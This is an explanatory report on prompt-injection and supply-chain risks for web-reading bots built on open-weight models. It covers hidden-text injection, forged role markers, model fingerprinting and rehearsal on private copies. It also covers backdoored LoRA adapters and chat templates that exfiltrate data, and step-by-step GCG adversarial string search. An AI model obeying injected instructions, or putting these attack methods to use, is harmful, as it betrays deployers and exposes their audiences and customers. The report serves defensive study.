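# Security risks of open-weight language models run by third parties as bots that read the public web

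## How a bot reads the web, and what it means that its model is public

An open-weight language model is a text-generating program whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Some people use these models to run bots, which are programs that feed outside text to a language model and post, reply or act on the output without a person checking each step. A bot that reads the public web takes in text written by strangers. Someone who wants to control the bot can put instructions for the model in a web page or comment. Because the model is public, they can first test those instructions on an identical copy.

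A third-party deployer is anyone who runs a model they did not train, and there are many of them. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed-weight models, whose weights stay with the developer and which others reach through a hosted service. Deployers have little reason to avoid open models on quality grounds, since Mozilla estimates that they trail closed ones by about four months.

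In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small regional news group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server. Its bot reads the replies under the group's social media posts, opens the pages that readers link to, writes short summaries and posts them from the group's account. To post, the bot sends an account token, a secret string that the social network accepts in place of a password. No editor sees the summaries before the bot posts them.

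### From a linked page to a post

A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens. A token in this sense is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, stored as a number, and has nothing to do with the account token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the two open-weight models it describes. From the sequence so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Let *s* stand for the tokens of the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions, placed before everything else), *u* for the request and *d* for a fetched web page. The model then computes

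P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

with *s*, *u* and *d* joined end to end. The page stands on the same side of the bar as the instructions, and the same arithmetic runs over both.

The software marks the boundaries between messages. According to OpenAI's (2025) format guide for gpt-oss, each message starts with a special token, followed by the name of a role, the text, and a closing token. When instructions conflict, the roles rank in descending order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant, and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message. A web page comes back as the output of a browsing tool, so it has the lowest rank.

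An uneventful reading by the news bot runs as follows.

1. A reader replies to a post about school closures with a link to the council's budget page.
2. The bot's program downloads the page and strips it down to plain text.
3. The program builds the sequence: the system prompt (summarise neutrally, sixty words at most), a request to summarise the linked page, then the reply and the text of the page.
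4. The model continues the sequence. Its continuation is a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that asks the program to publish the sixty words it contains.
5. The program recognises the format and publishes the words, using the account token.

The model only produces text. The program around it posts that text publicly, and in a bot this simple, the program will post any text that is in the right format.

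### Why the sequence does not keep orders apart from data

Databases, which take commands in a language called SQL, had a similar problem. For years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms, and careless programs pasted them into commands and ran them. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the program send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no such fix, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise says in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels.

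Role markers arguably provide such a separation, and training models to respect them gives some protection. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden, fake user command to send a secret file to an outside server. Most of the models complied in 0 to 2% of attempts, but gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, complied in 26%.

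Their explanation for the low figures is less comforting. They think the models recognise familiar attacks and do not track where a piece of text came from. To test this, they built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical, neutral web text wrapped in each of the five kinds of role marker, so the probes could learn only the trace each marker leaves. Then they wrapped text written by real users in the markers for tool output. If the markers determined the role a model assigns, the probes should have classed nearly all of this text as tool output. Across four open-weight models, the probes instead gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output, so the models largely treated text that sounds like a user as user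 text, despite the markers.

The same team then kept one hostile command fixed and varied only the wording around it, using 212 templates. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the command scored as least user-like on the probes to 70% where it scored as most user-like. This is a correlation, and persuasive wording could in principle affect both the probe scores and the success rate. A separate test on forged reasoning gives better evidence of cause. Rephrasing the forgeries to keep their argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut success from 61% to 10%. The probe results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and may not hold unchanged for much larger ones.

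An attacker can also forge the markers. A web page may contain the characters that spell a marker, and the tokenizer, the program that turns characters into tokens, determines whether the model receives them as a real marker or as ordinary text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two encodings, with the visible text held constant, in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. On three of four open-weight model families, encoding the forged markers as ordinary text lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, represented by Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by 8 points, because that model still treated the forged turn as real based on its wording.

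The tokenizer runs on the server, so a news group that hosts its own model decides, probably without knowing it, whether forged markers are treated as real ones. vLLM, a common program for serving models, treats them as real. The usual remedy is a tokenizer option that covers only the markers declared special in the model's configuration file. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of them, the option did not cover the markers that enclose tool output, which is where the model receives the text of a web page.

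### The same steps with a hostile page

Suppose the reply comes from someone who wants the group's followers to read a false story about a local company. This person has put up a page that looks like local news and added a paragraph in the same colour as the background. Human visitors do not notice the paragraph, but it remains when the bot's program reduces the page to plain text. In it, the person poses as the group's editors and asks the model to include a certain claim and a certain link in the next post.

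Steps 1 to 3 run as before. At step 4 the model may summarise the visible story, remark on the odd paragraph, or produce a tool call that contains the attacker's claim. If it produces the tool call, step 5 publishes the claim under the group's name. The attacker has not stolen the account token or broken into the server, and every component has worked as designed. Security engineers call the bot in this case a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises deployers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the bot's tools. For the news bot, that means publishing anything the account can post.

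The general term for this technique, prompt injection, dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read later, without interacting with the system directly. NIST notes that the user is often the victim in this case. Jailbreaking, which is distinct from prompt injection, means trying to get a model to produce output that its developer has forbidden. Attackers may combine it with either kind of injection.

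Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, set out the indirect form. Earlier work had assumed that whoever wrote the hostile prompt was also the person using the model. They observed that once a model retrieves outside documents, anybody who can write such a document can address the model, and they listed ways of getting the text there:

- websites and social media posts that a search will turn up
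- emails that an assistant processes
- text that a user copies from a page and pastes into a chat
- images, for models that accept them
- a short instruction that sends the model to fetch a longer one elsewhere

They tried the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions invisible to the user still affected the model. They also demonstrated data theft, false summaries, and messages that spread like a computer worm when a model copies them to new victims. An injection could outlast a single session if the application saved it to a memory that the model reads again. The paper gives worked examples but no success rates, so it shows that such attacks were possible but not how often they succeed. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center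 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls these attacks agent hijacking.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection is slightly less clear for a bot that answers the public. The news group treats replies as material to read, so a hostile reply is an indirect injection, like a hostile page. Another deployer might feed replies to the model as user messages, in which case strangers would be users and rank above any web page in the gpt-oss order.

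### What the group downloaded and what it added

A weight release is a set of files. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are 116.8 billion numbers in a 60.8-gibibyte download. OpenAI compressed most of them to 4.25 bits each so that the model fits on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The release also includes the tokenizer, the message format with its markers, a licence that permits commercial use, and sample code for a browsing tool and for running programs. The much larger Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral put on Hugging Face in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). At the same compression it would fill over 500 gigabytes.

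Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release its training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the description of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate term for these models than "open-source".

Unofficial copies of a model's files also circulate. Hugging Face's catalogue, *Models*, had 3,192,960 entries in late October 2026. These include image and video models, and many are altered copies of other entries, including compressed versions, versions with further training and versions labelled "uncensored". One compressed copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was listed with 1.38 million downloads, compared with 117,000 for the developer's own files. An outsider who knows which model a bot uses may still not know which copy it runs.

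The deployer builds the rest of the bot around the model. The news group wrote the system prompt and connected two tools, one that fetches pages and one that posts. It might add a memory, which is stored text that the program puts back into later sequences, so that the bot can follow a story over several days. It might fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a few thousand of its own past summaries. It could also install filters that screen the model's input or output. One such filter is OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text by a policy that the deployer writes. A downloadable filter is as public as the model, so an attacker can test attacks on both before using them against the bot.

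Someone has to build each of these additions. OpenAI warns that some deployers of gpt-oss will have to add safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself. It calls its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because it cannot know what systems others will build.

When a customer rents a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, sees the traffic, can suspend a customer who seems to be probing for weaknesses, and can replace a weak model for every customer at once. With a downloaded model, either the deployer does this work or nobody does. OpenAI does not serve the gpt-oss weights through its API or ChatGPT, and according to the gpt-oss model card, it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release. A corrected version helps only those who install it. A hosting company can also run an open-weight model and rent it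 out. The host then controls the server, including the tokenizer settings, but the weights remain available to everyone.

Renting does not make injection go away, as the Bing Chat demonstrations showed. What it removes is the attacker's private copy.

### Kinds of access, and how studies count success

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. Black-box access means an attacker can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Someone with black-box access to the news bot can post replies and watch what the account publishes, which is slow and leaves a public trail. White-box access means having the weights. With them, an attacker can compute how each small change to an input alters the probability of a given output, and can use a program to search for text that produces the output they want.

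NIST defines white-box attacks more strictly, as those in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. It calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". By this definition, someone who has the news group's model but hasn't seen its system prompt, fine-tuning or filters is a gray-box attacker. But NIST also uses the term more loosely, writing that open-weight models give "ready white-box access". The looser sense is convenient for open-weight models, as long as readers remember that an attacker who has the weights may not know the other parts of the bot.

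The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success. Zhan and colleagues count a success when the model's next output includes a call to the attacker's tool, whereas Ye and colleagues count one only when the agent has uploaded the file. A study of the news bot that counted only posts with the attacker's link would miss an attack that made the bot leave an awkward fact out of a summary.

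The denominator used to calculate a success rate matters at least as much. In the competition that CAISI describes, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The success rate per model was therefore 100%, but the rate per attempt could still be low. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

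A low success rate per attack is weak protection for a bot that reads all day. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of working and an attacker tries a hundred of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. Near-copies of a bad attack tend to fail together, and an attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance than the formula gives.

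## Who could attack such a bot, what they know and what they gain

The attacker in the news bot example owned a web page and wanted a false story published. Other attackers would reach the bot by a different route or want something else from it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and describes attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. These categories suit a bot that reads the web, although public weights complicate the knowledge category.

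### Positions and goals

In Chu's scheme, an external attacker has no access to the system and can only place content where the agent will find it. Site owners, commenters and advertisers are all external, but they have different powers.

A site owner controls the whole page and, after recognising a bot, can show it a different version from the one people see, which security researchers call cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) notes that AI agents are easy to recognise because their browsers look much more alike than those of human visitors. Their behaviour also distinguishes them from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) had seven browsing agents and a number of people book flights, shop and use a forum on a test site. A classifier using features such as typing, scrolling and mouse movement detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by the web security company Cloudflare detected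 one. The news bot never types or scrolls, so it should be even easier to spot.

A commenter needs only an account to attack the bot. Comments are short, they sit among other people's text, and a moderator may delete them, but the commenter can watch how the bot responds and try again. If the deployer feeds replies to the model as user messages, the commenter also gains what Chu calls a semi-trusted position, meaning a user's legitimate but limited access.

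Advertisers pay to put text on other people's pages, including pages the deployer trusts, so a list of approved sites does not keep them out. An advertising network may reject the text, and a bot that reduces a page to plain text may never load adverts that arrive through separate scripts. Sponsored articles and product descriptions are more likely to reach the bot.

The remaining attacker position Chu describes is in the supply chain. An attacker there can upload an altered copy of a model before the deployer has built anything, and may never need to contact the bot.

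Chu sorts attackers' goals by the three classic properties of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the news bot, an attacker might have five such goals, which differ in how much the attacker has to know.

| Goal | What it would mean for the news bot | What the attacker has to know or get right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets (confidentiality) | The system prompt or stored notes appear in a public post | What the model's input contains. The account token is out of reach if the program never puts it there |
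| False posts (integrity) | The attacker's claim or link appears under the group's name | Very little, since the bot publishes its output anyway |
| Unwanted actions (integrity) | A bot with more tools deletes posts or sends messages | Which tools exist and what format they expect |
| Wasted computation (availability) | The bot fetches page after page, or writes at great length | Whether the program limits the number of steps |
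| Spread to other bots (integrity) | A post carries instructions that hijack other bots that read it | Wording that survives the summary and also works on the other bots' models |

The most worrying goal of an attack on a bot this simple is therefore to make it publish false posts. Chu considers attacks on availability rare, because people who want to shut something down seldom make agents their main target. Some hijackers take over a malicious bot only to expose it.

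The persistence axis separates a single attempt from a long campaign. Chu also classifies attacks by the delay between planting and harm. A hostile page can take effect while the bot is reading it or later in the same session. It can also enter the bot's memory and act weeks afterwards, and a change to the weights can lie dormant until something triggers it. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant, so published benchmark scores mostly measure immediate effects.

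At Chu's middle level of knowledge, the attacker knows the system's architecture but not its weights. When the bot runs an open-weight model, the attacker often knows the weights but not the system's architecture. It is more useful to classify attackers by whether they know the exact weights, only the model family (for example, that the bot runs some version of Qwen), or neither.

### Finding out which model the bot runs

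An attacker can exploit the public weights by finding out or guessing which model the bot runs, testing attacks on a copy in private, and then publishing the text that worked.

An attacker cannot reliably identify the model behind a bot by asking its name. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that most models could not give their own name and that some gave the name of another developer's model. For example, openchat_3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT. The researchers think this usually happens because developers train models on text that other models generated. But even wrong answers help to tell models apart, and the researchers combined this question with others that models handle differently, such as harmful requests and sentences that mix languages.

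The researchers collected answers from 42 model versions under many system prompts and sampling settings, trained a classifier on them, and tested it with system prompts it had not seen. The classifier identified the right version about 90% of the time after three questions and 95% after eight. Accuracy was lowest, about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which the classifier mostly confused with close relatives such as a fine-tuned version of the same model. This confusion may matter little to an attacker, since a fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's weaknesses.

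These figures assume that the classifier was trained to recognize the model in question. When the team left a model out of the training and only added its answers to a reference database afterwards, accuracy fell to 81%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers the related problem of proving where a model came from, also describes identifying a model from its outputs alone as much less reliable than inspecting its weights, because outputs vary between runs. If a news group fine-tunes its model, an attacker will find it harder to identify.

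The news bot also doesn't answer questions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes active identification, in which the attacker can query the model, even indirectly through an application, from passive identification, in which they see only its output on inputs they do not control. An attacker can send the news bot a link to their own page and read the summary, but can't get it to answer a question without hijacking it first. Summaries may still be enough to identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues also identified models from their responses to ordinary tasks like rewriting and summarising, though this took more attempts than the eight special questions.

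If a bot does more than download text, site owners can also try to identify its model from its behavior. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a script on the page to record the clicks, scrolls and pauses of browsing agents, and tried to tell which of 14 models was in control. For most models they scored above 70% on F1, a measure that combines missed and false identifications, and the best score was 96%. The method depended heavily on the harness, the program that turns the model's output into clicks. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, although training on both restored most of the accuracy.

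Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, identified which model an agent runs on by disguising their questions as the checks that websites use to keep out bots. The agent had to pick, for example, an African animal from a list before the site would release the page. With ten such questions, they identified the right model among 25 with 99% accuracy. The news bot has no tool for filling in forms, so it would fail to get the page.

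An attacker can also skip identifying the model, assume that the bot runs one of the most downloaded ones, and accept that the text will fail on many bots. Publishing a hostile comment takes almost no money or effort, so the attacker loses little by guessing wrong.

### Rehearsal on a copy, and what it leaves out

Pasquini and colleagues point out that once attackers know a bot runs an open-weight model, they can download a copy and treat the case as a white-box attack. They can test drafts on the copy, revise them by hand or with a program, and put only the finished text on the web. Automated revision takes computing time but no further contact with the bot.

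The copy is not the bot, though. Several things stay unknown:

- The system prompt. A text that poses as the group's editors may work under one prompt and fail under another that tells the model to ignore requests found in pages.
- The tools. A program ignores tool calls in the wrong format. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, therefore assume an attacker who knows which actions the agent's software accepts. Many deployers use open-source frameworks with published formats, so this is often easy to guess.
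- Fine-tuning and compression. The deployer may have changed the weights or downloaded somebody else's altered copy.
- The surrounding text. The model reads the hostile passage together with other replies, the rest of the page and perhaps stored notes. A site owner controls more of this than a commenter does.

An attacker can fill some gaps in their knowledge from outside. The news bot's posts suggest that its system prompt specifies a length limit and a neutral tone, which helps in reconstructing the prompt. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for whether two chatbots have different system prompts. Its AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per chatbot, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test could help an attacker check a reconstructed prompt against the real one, but it does not reveal the wording. Collecting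 50 conversations would also be slow with a bot that only posts summaries.

The attacker can also test candidate texts under dozens of invented system prompts and keep one that works under most of them. This resembles how Pasquini and colleagues trained their classifier to handle settings that were not in its training data. A text chosen this way has a good chance of working on the real bot, but the attacker can only be sure by trying it live, in public.

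### Does it matter that the weights are public?

The usual argument against running a bot on public weights consists of four structural claims, none of which depends on how well a particular model resists attack.

Attackers who rehearse on a private copy of the model leave no trace at a provider, but the rest of the attack is still visible. Identifying the model may require questioning the live bot, and the finished text sits on a public page. Attackers can also avoid practising on the victim when the weights are closed. Pasquini and colleagues note that once attackers have identified a closed model, they can test against the developer's own interface, where the deployer sees none of it. Only the developer then has a record of the tests, and it helps only if somebody examines it. Public weights therefore remove one chance of detection. The size of that chance is hard to estimate from outside,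 but none of these points reduces it to zero.

A developer can also ban a customer from a rented model, but nobody can take back a downloaded one. A ban does little against indirect injection, because the attacker does not have to be a customer. When a bot on a rented model reads a hostile page, the text reaches the developer through the deployer's account, so suspending that account would cut off the victim. A ban can interrupt the attacker's rehearsal, but only until the attacker opens another account or practises on a different model and hopes that the result carries over. For both open and closed models, the parties who can act directly against the attacker are the social network, which can remove the commenter, and the deployer, which can block the site.

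The weakest of the four arguments against open weights is that many bots share the same flaw, so a text written for one copy of a popular model will work on thousands of others. This applies at least as much to closed models, because all customers of the same version rent the same weights, while open-weight deployers compress, fine-tune and reformat theirs. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted 3,130 distinct chat templates, the small programs that put role markers around messages, among the models that Hugging Face hosted in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Nobody introduced this variety as a defence, though, and an attacker who knows which variant a bot uses can download it.

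Each deployer of an open-weight model has to repair its own copy, so a bot that nobody maintains may never get a corrected model. But the deployer doesn't have to wait for the developer, and can change the tokenizer settings, add a filter or switch models on the day it learns of a weakness. That freedom is very useful to a company with security engineers. A small news group without any would probably be better off with a rented model that its developer keeps up to date.

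Defenders of open weights can also appeal to a principle from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. By this standard, a bot is not safe if its safety depends on attackers being unable to examine its model. Weights can leak, and the identification studies show how much an outsider can learn without them. Publishing weights also lets more people look for faults. The probe experiments that revealed how models confuse roles needed access to internal activations, which outside researchers could not have had with a rented model.

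Kerckhoffs's principle does not imply that publishing a model makes it safer. A cipher's secrecy rests in a key that the owner can replace, and a language model has no such key. A secret system prompt doesn't serve as one, because the model does not reliably check incoming text against it. Public scrutiny also works best when the faults it finds can be repaired, and prompt injection so far has no complete repair. The principle is more useful as advice to the deployer, who should assume that the attacker knows the model and put the important limits in the software around it, for example in account permissions that the model cannot change.

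### Twenty readings of the same text

Suppose a hostile text succeeds in 30% of readings, and twenty bots read it. If the readings are independent, the chance that it fails on all twenty is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0008, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.9%. On average, six of the twenty bots will do what the attacker wants.

That result holds only if the bots fail independently, and identical bots may not. The software around a model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but a deployer can set it to take the most probable token every time. The same input then gives the same output, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding on different machines. If twenty bots run the same model with the same system prompt and settings and read the same page, their readings count as one trial, and an attack on that page works on either all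 of them or none.

In that case, the 30% reflects the attacker's ignorance of the system prompt rather than chance in each reading. The text works under 30% of the system prompts that the deployer might plausibly have written. The chance of at least one success is therefore 30% rather than 99.9%. On average the attacker still compromises six of the twenty bots, but any single attack now compromises either all of them, with 30% probability, or none.

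Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let *q* be the success rate of the text under the bots' actual setup, which the attacker does not know. Given *q*, and assuming separate random draws, the chance of at least one success in *n* readings is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Averaged over the values *q* might take, it is

P(at least one success) = 1 − E[(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

With an average *q* of 0.3 and twenty readings, the chance of at least one success is at most 99.9%. It is that high only if *q* is 0.3 under every setup, and it falls to 30% if *q* is always either 0 or 1. The chance rises again if the bots differ from one another. For example, if the twenty bots are deterministic and come in four groups of five, each group with its own independently written prompt, the chance is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%.

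Even with random sampling, *q* can be very high or very low. Yan and colleagues asked models to choose a colour of the rainbow in 20 separate trials. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red every time, and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue every time. The trials show that repeated runs of one model can agree completely, although picking a colour differs from obeying a hidden instruction.

Deterministic output also makes it more informative to test an attack in advance. An attacker who knew the entire setup could run the text once on their own machine, see whether it worked, and publish only a version that did, which would then make all twenty bots fail. Identical deterministic bots are protected only while the attacker doesn't know some part of the setup.

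### Models that arrive already tampered with

The attacks described so far leave the model unchanged, but a supplier can train a backdoor into it. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger, when it does what the supplier trained it to do. The trigger can be a phrase that anyone might write, so the supplier doesn't need to find a weakness in the model or write a prompt that manipulates it.

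Adapters are a convenient place to hide one. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task. The common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns untouched and adds

Δ*W* = (α/*r*) *A*<sup>T</sup>*B*

where *A* is an *r* × *m* matrix, *B* is an *r* × *n* matrix, α is a scaling factor and the rank *r* is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Such files are quick to train and share. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them, and users often install one after no more than a quick check.

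In *The Philosopher's Stone* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Dong, Xue and colleagues tested what a malicious adapter could do. One of their methods, Fusion, trains a small adapter that links a trigger very strongly to the attacker's output, then adds it to a popular, harmless adapter. The combined adapter keeps the harmless one's useful skills, and the attacker doesn't need the harmless one's training data.

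In the main experiment, the team attached such an adapter to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could run commands on a computer. The trigger was a routine request to install a code editor, and the attacker wanted the model to respond by downloading and running a script from the attacker's address. Training used one consumer graphics card. The team tested 100 rewordings of the request, since a victim would not use the exact phrase. With the best Fusion setting, the model produced a working malicious command in 86% of cases, compared with at most 64% for ordinary training on poisoned examples. It never did so on unrelated commands. Fusion failed in a similar test with phishing emails, where the ordinary method reached 63%.

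The adapters could also spread false information, which is closer to what an attacker would want from a news bot. After training on data in which 100 examples, or 1%, were poisoned, a Chinese medical model recommended the attacker's drug in over 92.5% of triggered answers. Thirty volunteers who compared answers to ordinary questions could hardly tell the malicious models from clean ones.

Dong and colleagues put the triggers in the user's own requests. They suggest that an attacker could also plant them in documents the model will process, but they did not test this. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on web pages. They trained agents based on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to browse simulated websites, and poisoned part of the training data. The trigger was harmless-looking text in a hidden page element, meant to make the agent send the user's task to an outside server. With 454 poisoned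 examples, 1% of the total, the agent did so in 99.1% of tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier study, BadAgent, in which triggers on a page made agents click a malicious element or buy a product of the attacker's choice. Success rates were above 85%, but the main experiments poisoned half of the training data.

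A deployer cannot count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned browsing model on clean data, the trigger still worked every time.

Fine-tuning can even introduce a weakness. In another experiment by the same team, the attacker controlled only some web pages. A larger model browsed them, obeyed the instructions hidden there, and produced bad examples for training a smaller model. The hidden instructions worked on the smaller model in 41% of tasks before this training and 92% afterwards. The team tried four filters on the training data. The best caught 69% of the bad examples without false alarms but missed about 370, more than the 225 that had been enough for a measurable effect in earlier tests. A news group that fine-tunes its model on the bot's own past summaries takes a comparable risk if the bot was hijacked by a page it read for any of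 them.

A supplier may be able to attack a bot without changing the model's weights. Fogel and colleagues added a few lines to the chat template packaged with a GGUF model, so that the template inserts the attacker's instructions whenever a trigger appears. The instructions go above the deployer's system prompt, so a filter that inspects incoming web pages does not catch them. In a demonstration with a shopping agent, the trigger was a pair of terms found on ordinary payment forms, so the attacker did not have to plant anything on the site. In all four trials that reached the payment page, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that did not get that far, it behaved normally. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. However, a deployer can read the template and compare it with the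 one the developer published.

Altered weights are harder to inspect, and the evidence on detecting them is mixed. Dong and colleagues tried three methods on their adapters:

- They looked for unusual values in the weight matrices, but the malicious adapters resembled clean ones trained with the same settings.
- They ran 600 test prompts of the same general type as the trigger, which produced the attacker's keyword in fewer than 4% of cases.
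- They trained the adapters further on clean data for up to twice the original number of steps, and the backdoors survived.

The detector that Boisvert and colleagues tried on their poisoned models caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues got much better results in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). They computed 20 statistics from each adapter's weights, where Dong and colleagues had looked only at the largest values in two matrices, and trained a classifier on known clean and poisoned examples. It sorted new adapters for three small models without error. It might not recognise a backdoor from a supplier who knows the method and trains the adapter to evade it, which would be a harder test. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attacker who needs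 only an adapter's published files and a description of its task to make a poisoned version that looks the same from outside. Most deployers would be safer taking the model and its adapters directly from a developer they have reason to trust.

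## Laboratory attacks that use the weights

An attacker with white-box access can use a search program to write hostile text. Most published tests on text use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) or a method derived from it.

### Searching for text with gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced GCG, a jailbreaking method. GCG searches for a string that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model begin its answer by agreeing. The same search works for prompt injection if the attacker changes the target output.

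Suppose the attacker wants the news bot's model to produce a tool call that contains a certain link. Call the tokens of that output *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>*T*</sub>. The attacker's page has an ordinary sentence asking for the post, followed by a string *x* of about 20 tokens that the program may change. With *s*, *u* and *d* standing for the system prompt, the request and the rest of the page, the program looks for the *x* that minimises

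L(*x*) = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> log P(*t*<sub>*j*</sub> | *s*, *u*, *d*, *x*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*j*−1</sub>)

This quantity, the loss, falls towards zero as the probability of the model producing the target approaches 1. If the target has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 3.5 and the whole target appears 3% of the time. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.05 and the whole target appears 95% of the time.

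With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible strings of 20 tokens, far too many to try. GCG instead improves one string step by step:

1. The program starts with 20 arbitrary tokens.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token stood there. The program keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
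3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting text and computes the true loss.
4. It keeps the text with the lowest loss and goes back to step 2, usually for 500 rounds.

The program has to compute the true loss because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large change. The finished string is usually gibberish to a human reader.

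In one test, Zou and colleagues tried to make models produce 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG produced 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tests swaps at only one position per round, produced 25% and 3%. This test is closer to hijacking a bot than the better-known jailbreak tests are, because the program around a bot ignores a tool call unless its format is exactly right.

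It is not clear how much the gradient contributes. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) compared GCG with a version that picks its candidate tokens at random but is otherwise the same. Neither version had a consistent advantage across 50 prompt injection examples after averaging over several runs, and the random starting string affected the results more than the gradient did. If that holds generally, the main benefit of having the weights is that the attacker can score a huge number of drafts exactly and in private.

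### What the search costs

With 500 rounds of 512 candidates, GCG runs the model 256,000 times and computes 500 gradients to produce about 20 tokens. An attacker with a private copy of the model needs only electricity and time to do this. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran all their experiments, including GCG against models of 8 billion parameters, on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

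Sending the same candidates to the live news bot at one reply a minute would take 178 days and leave 256,000 strange replies under the group's posts. The posts also don't include the probabilities that the search needs, so the attacker would have to use a different method.

Researchers have since published more than 30 successors to GCG. Some smooth the gradient over several rounds. Others search over blends of tokens at each position, which makes the gradient more informative, then settle on real tokens at the end. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents a library of these methods and had them write, test and revise new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents mostly recombined published ideas and tuned the settings, but the resulting methods still beat every method in the library.

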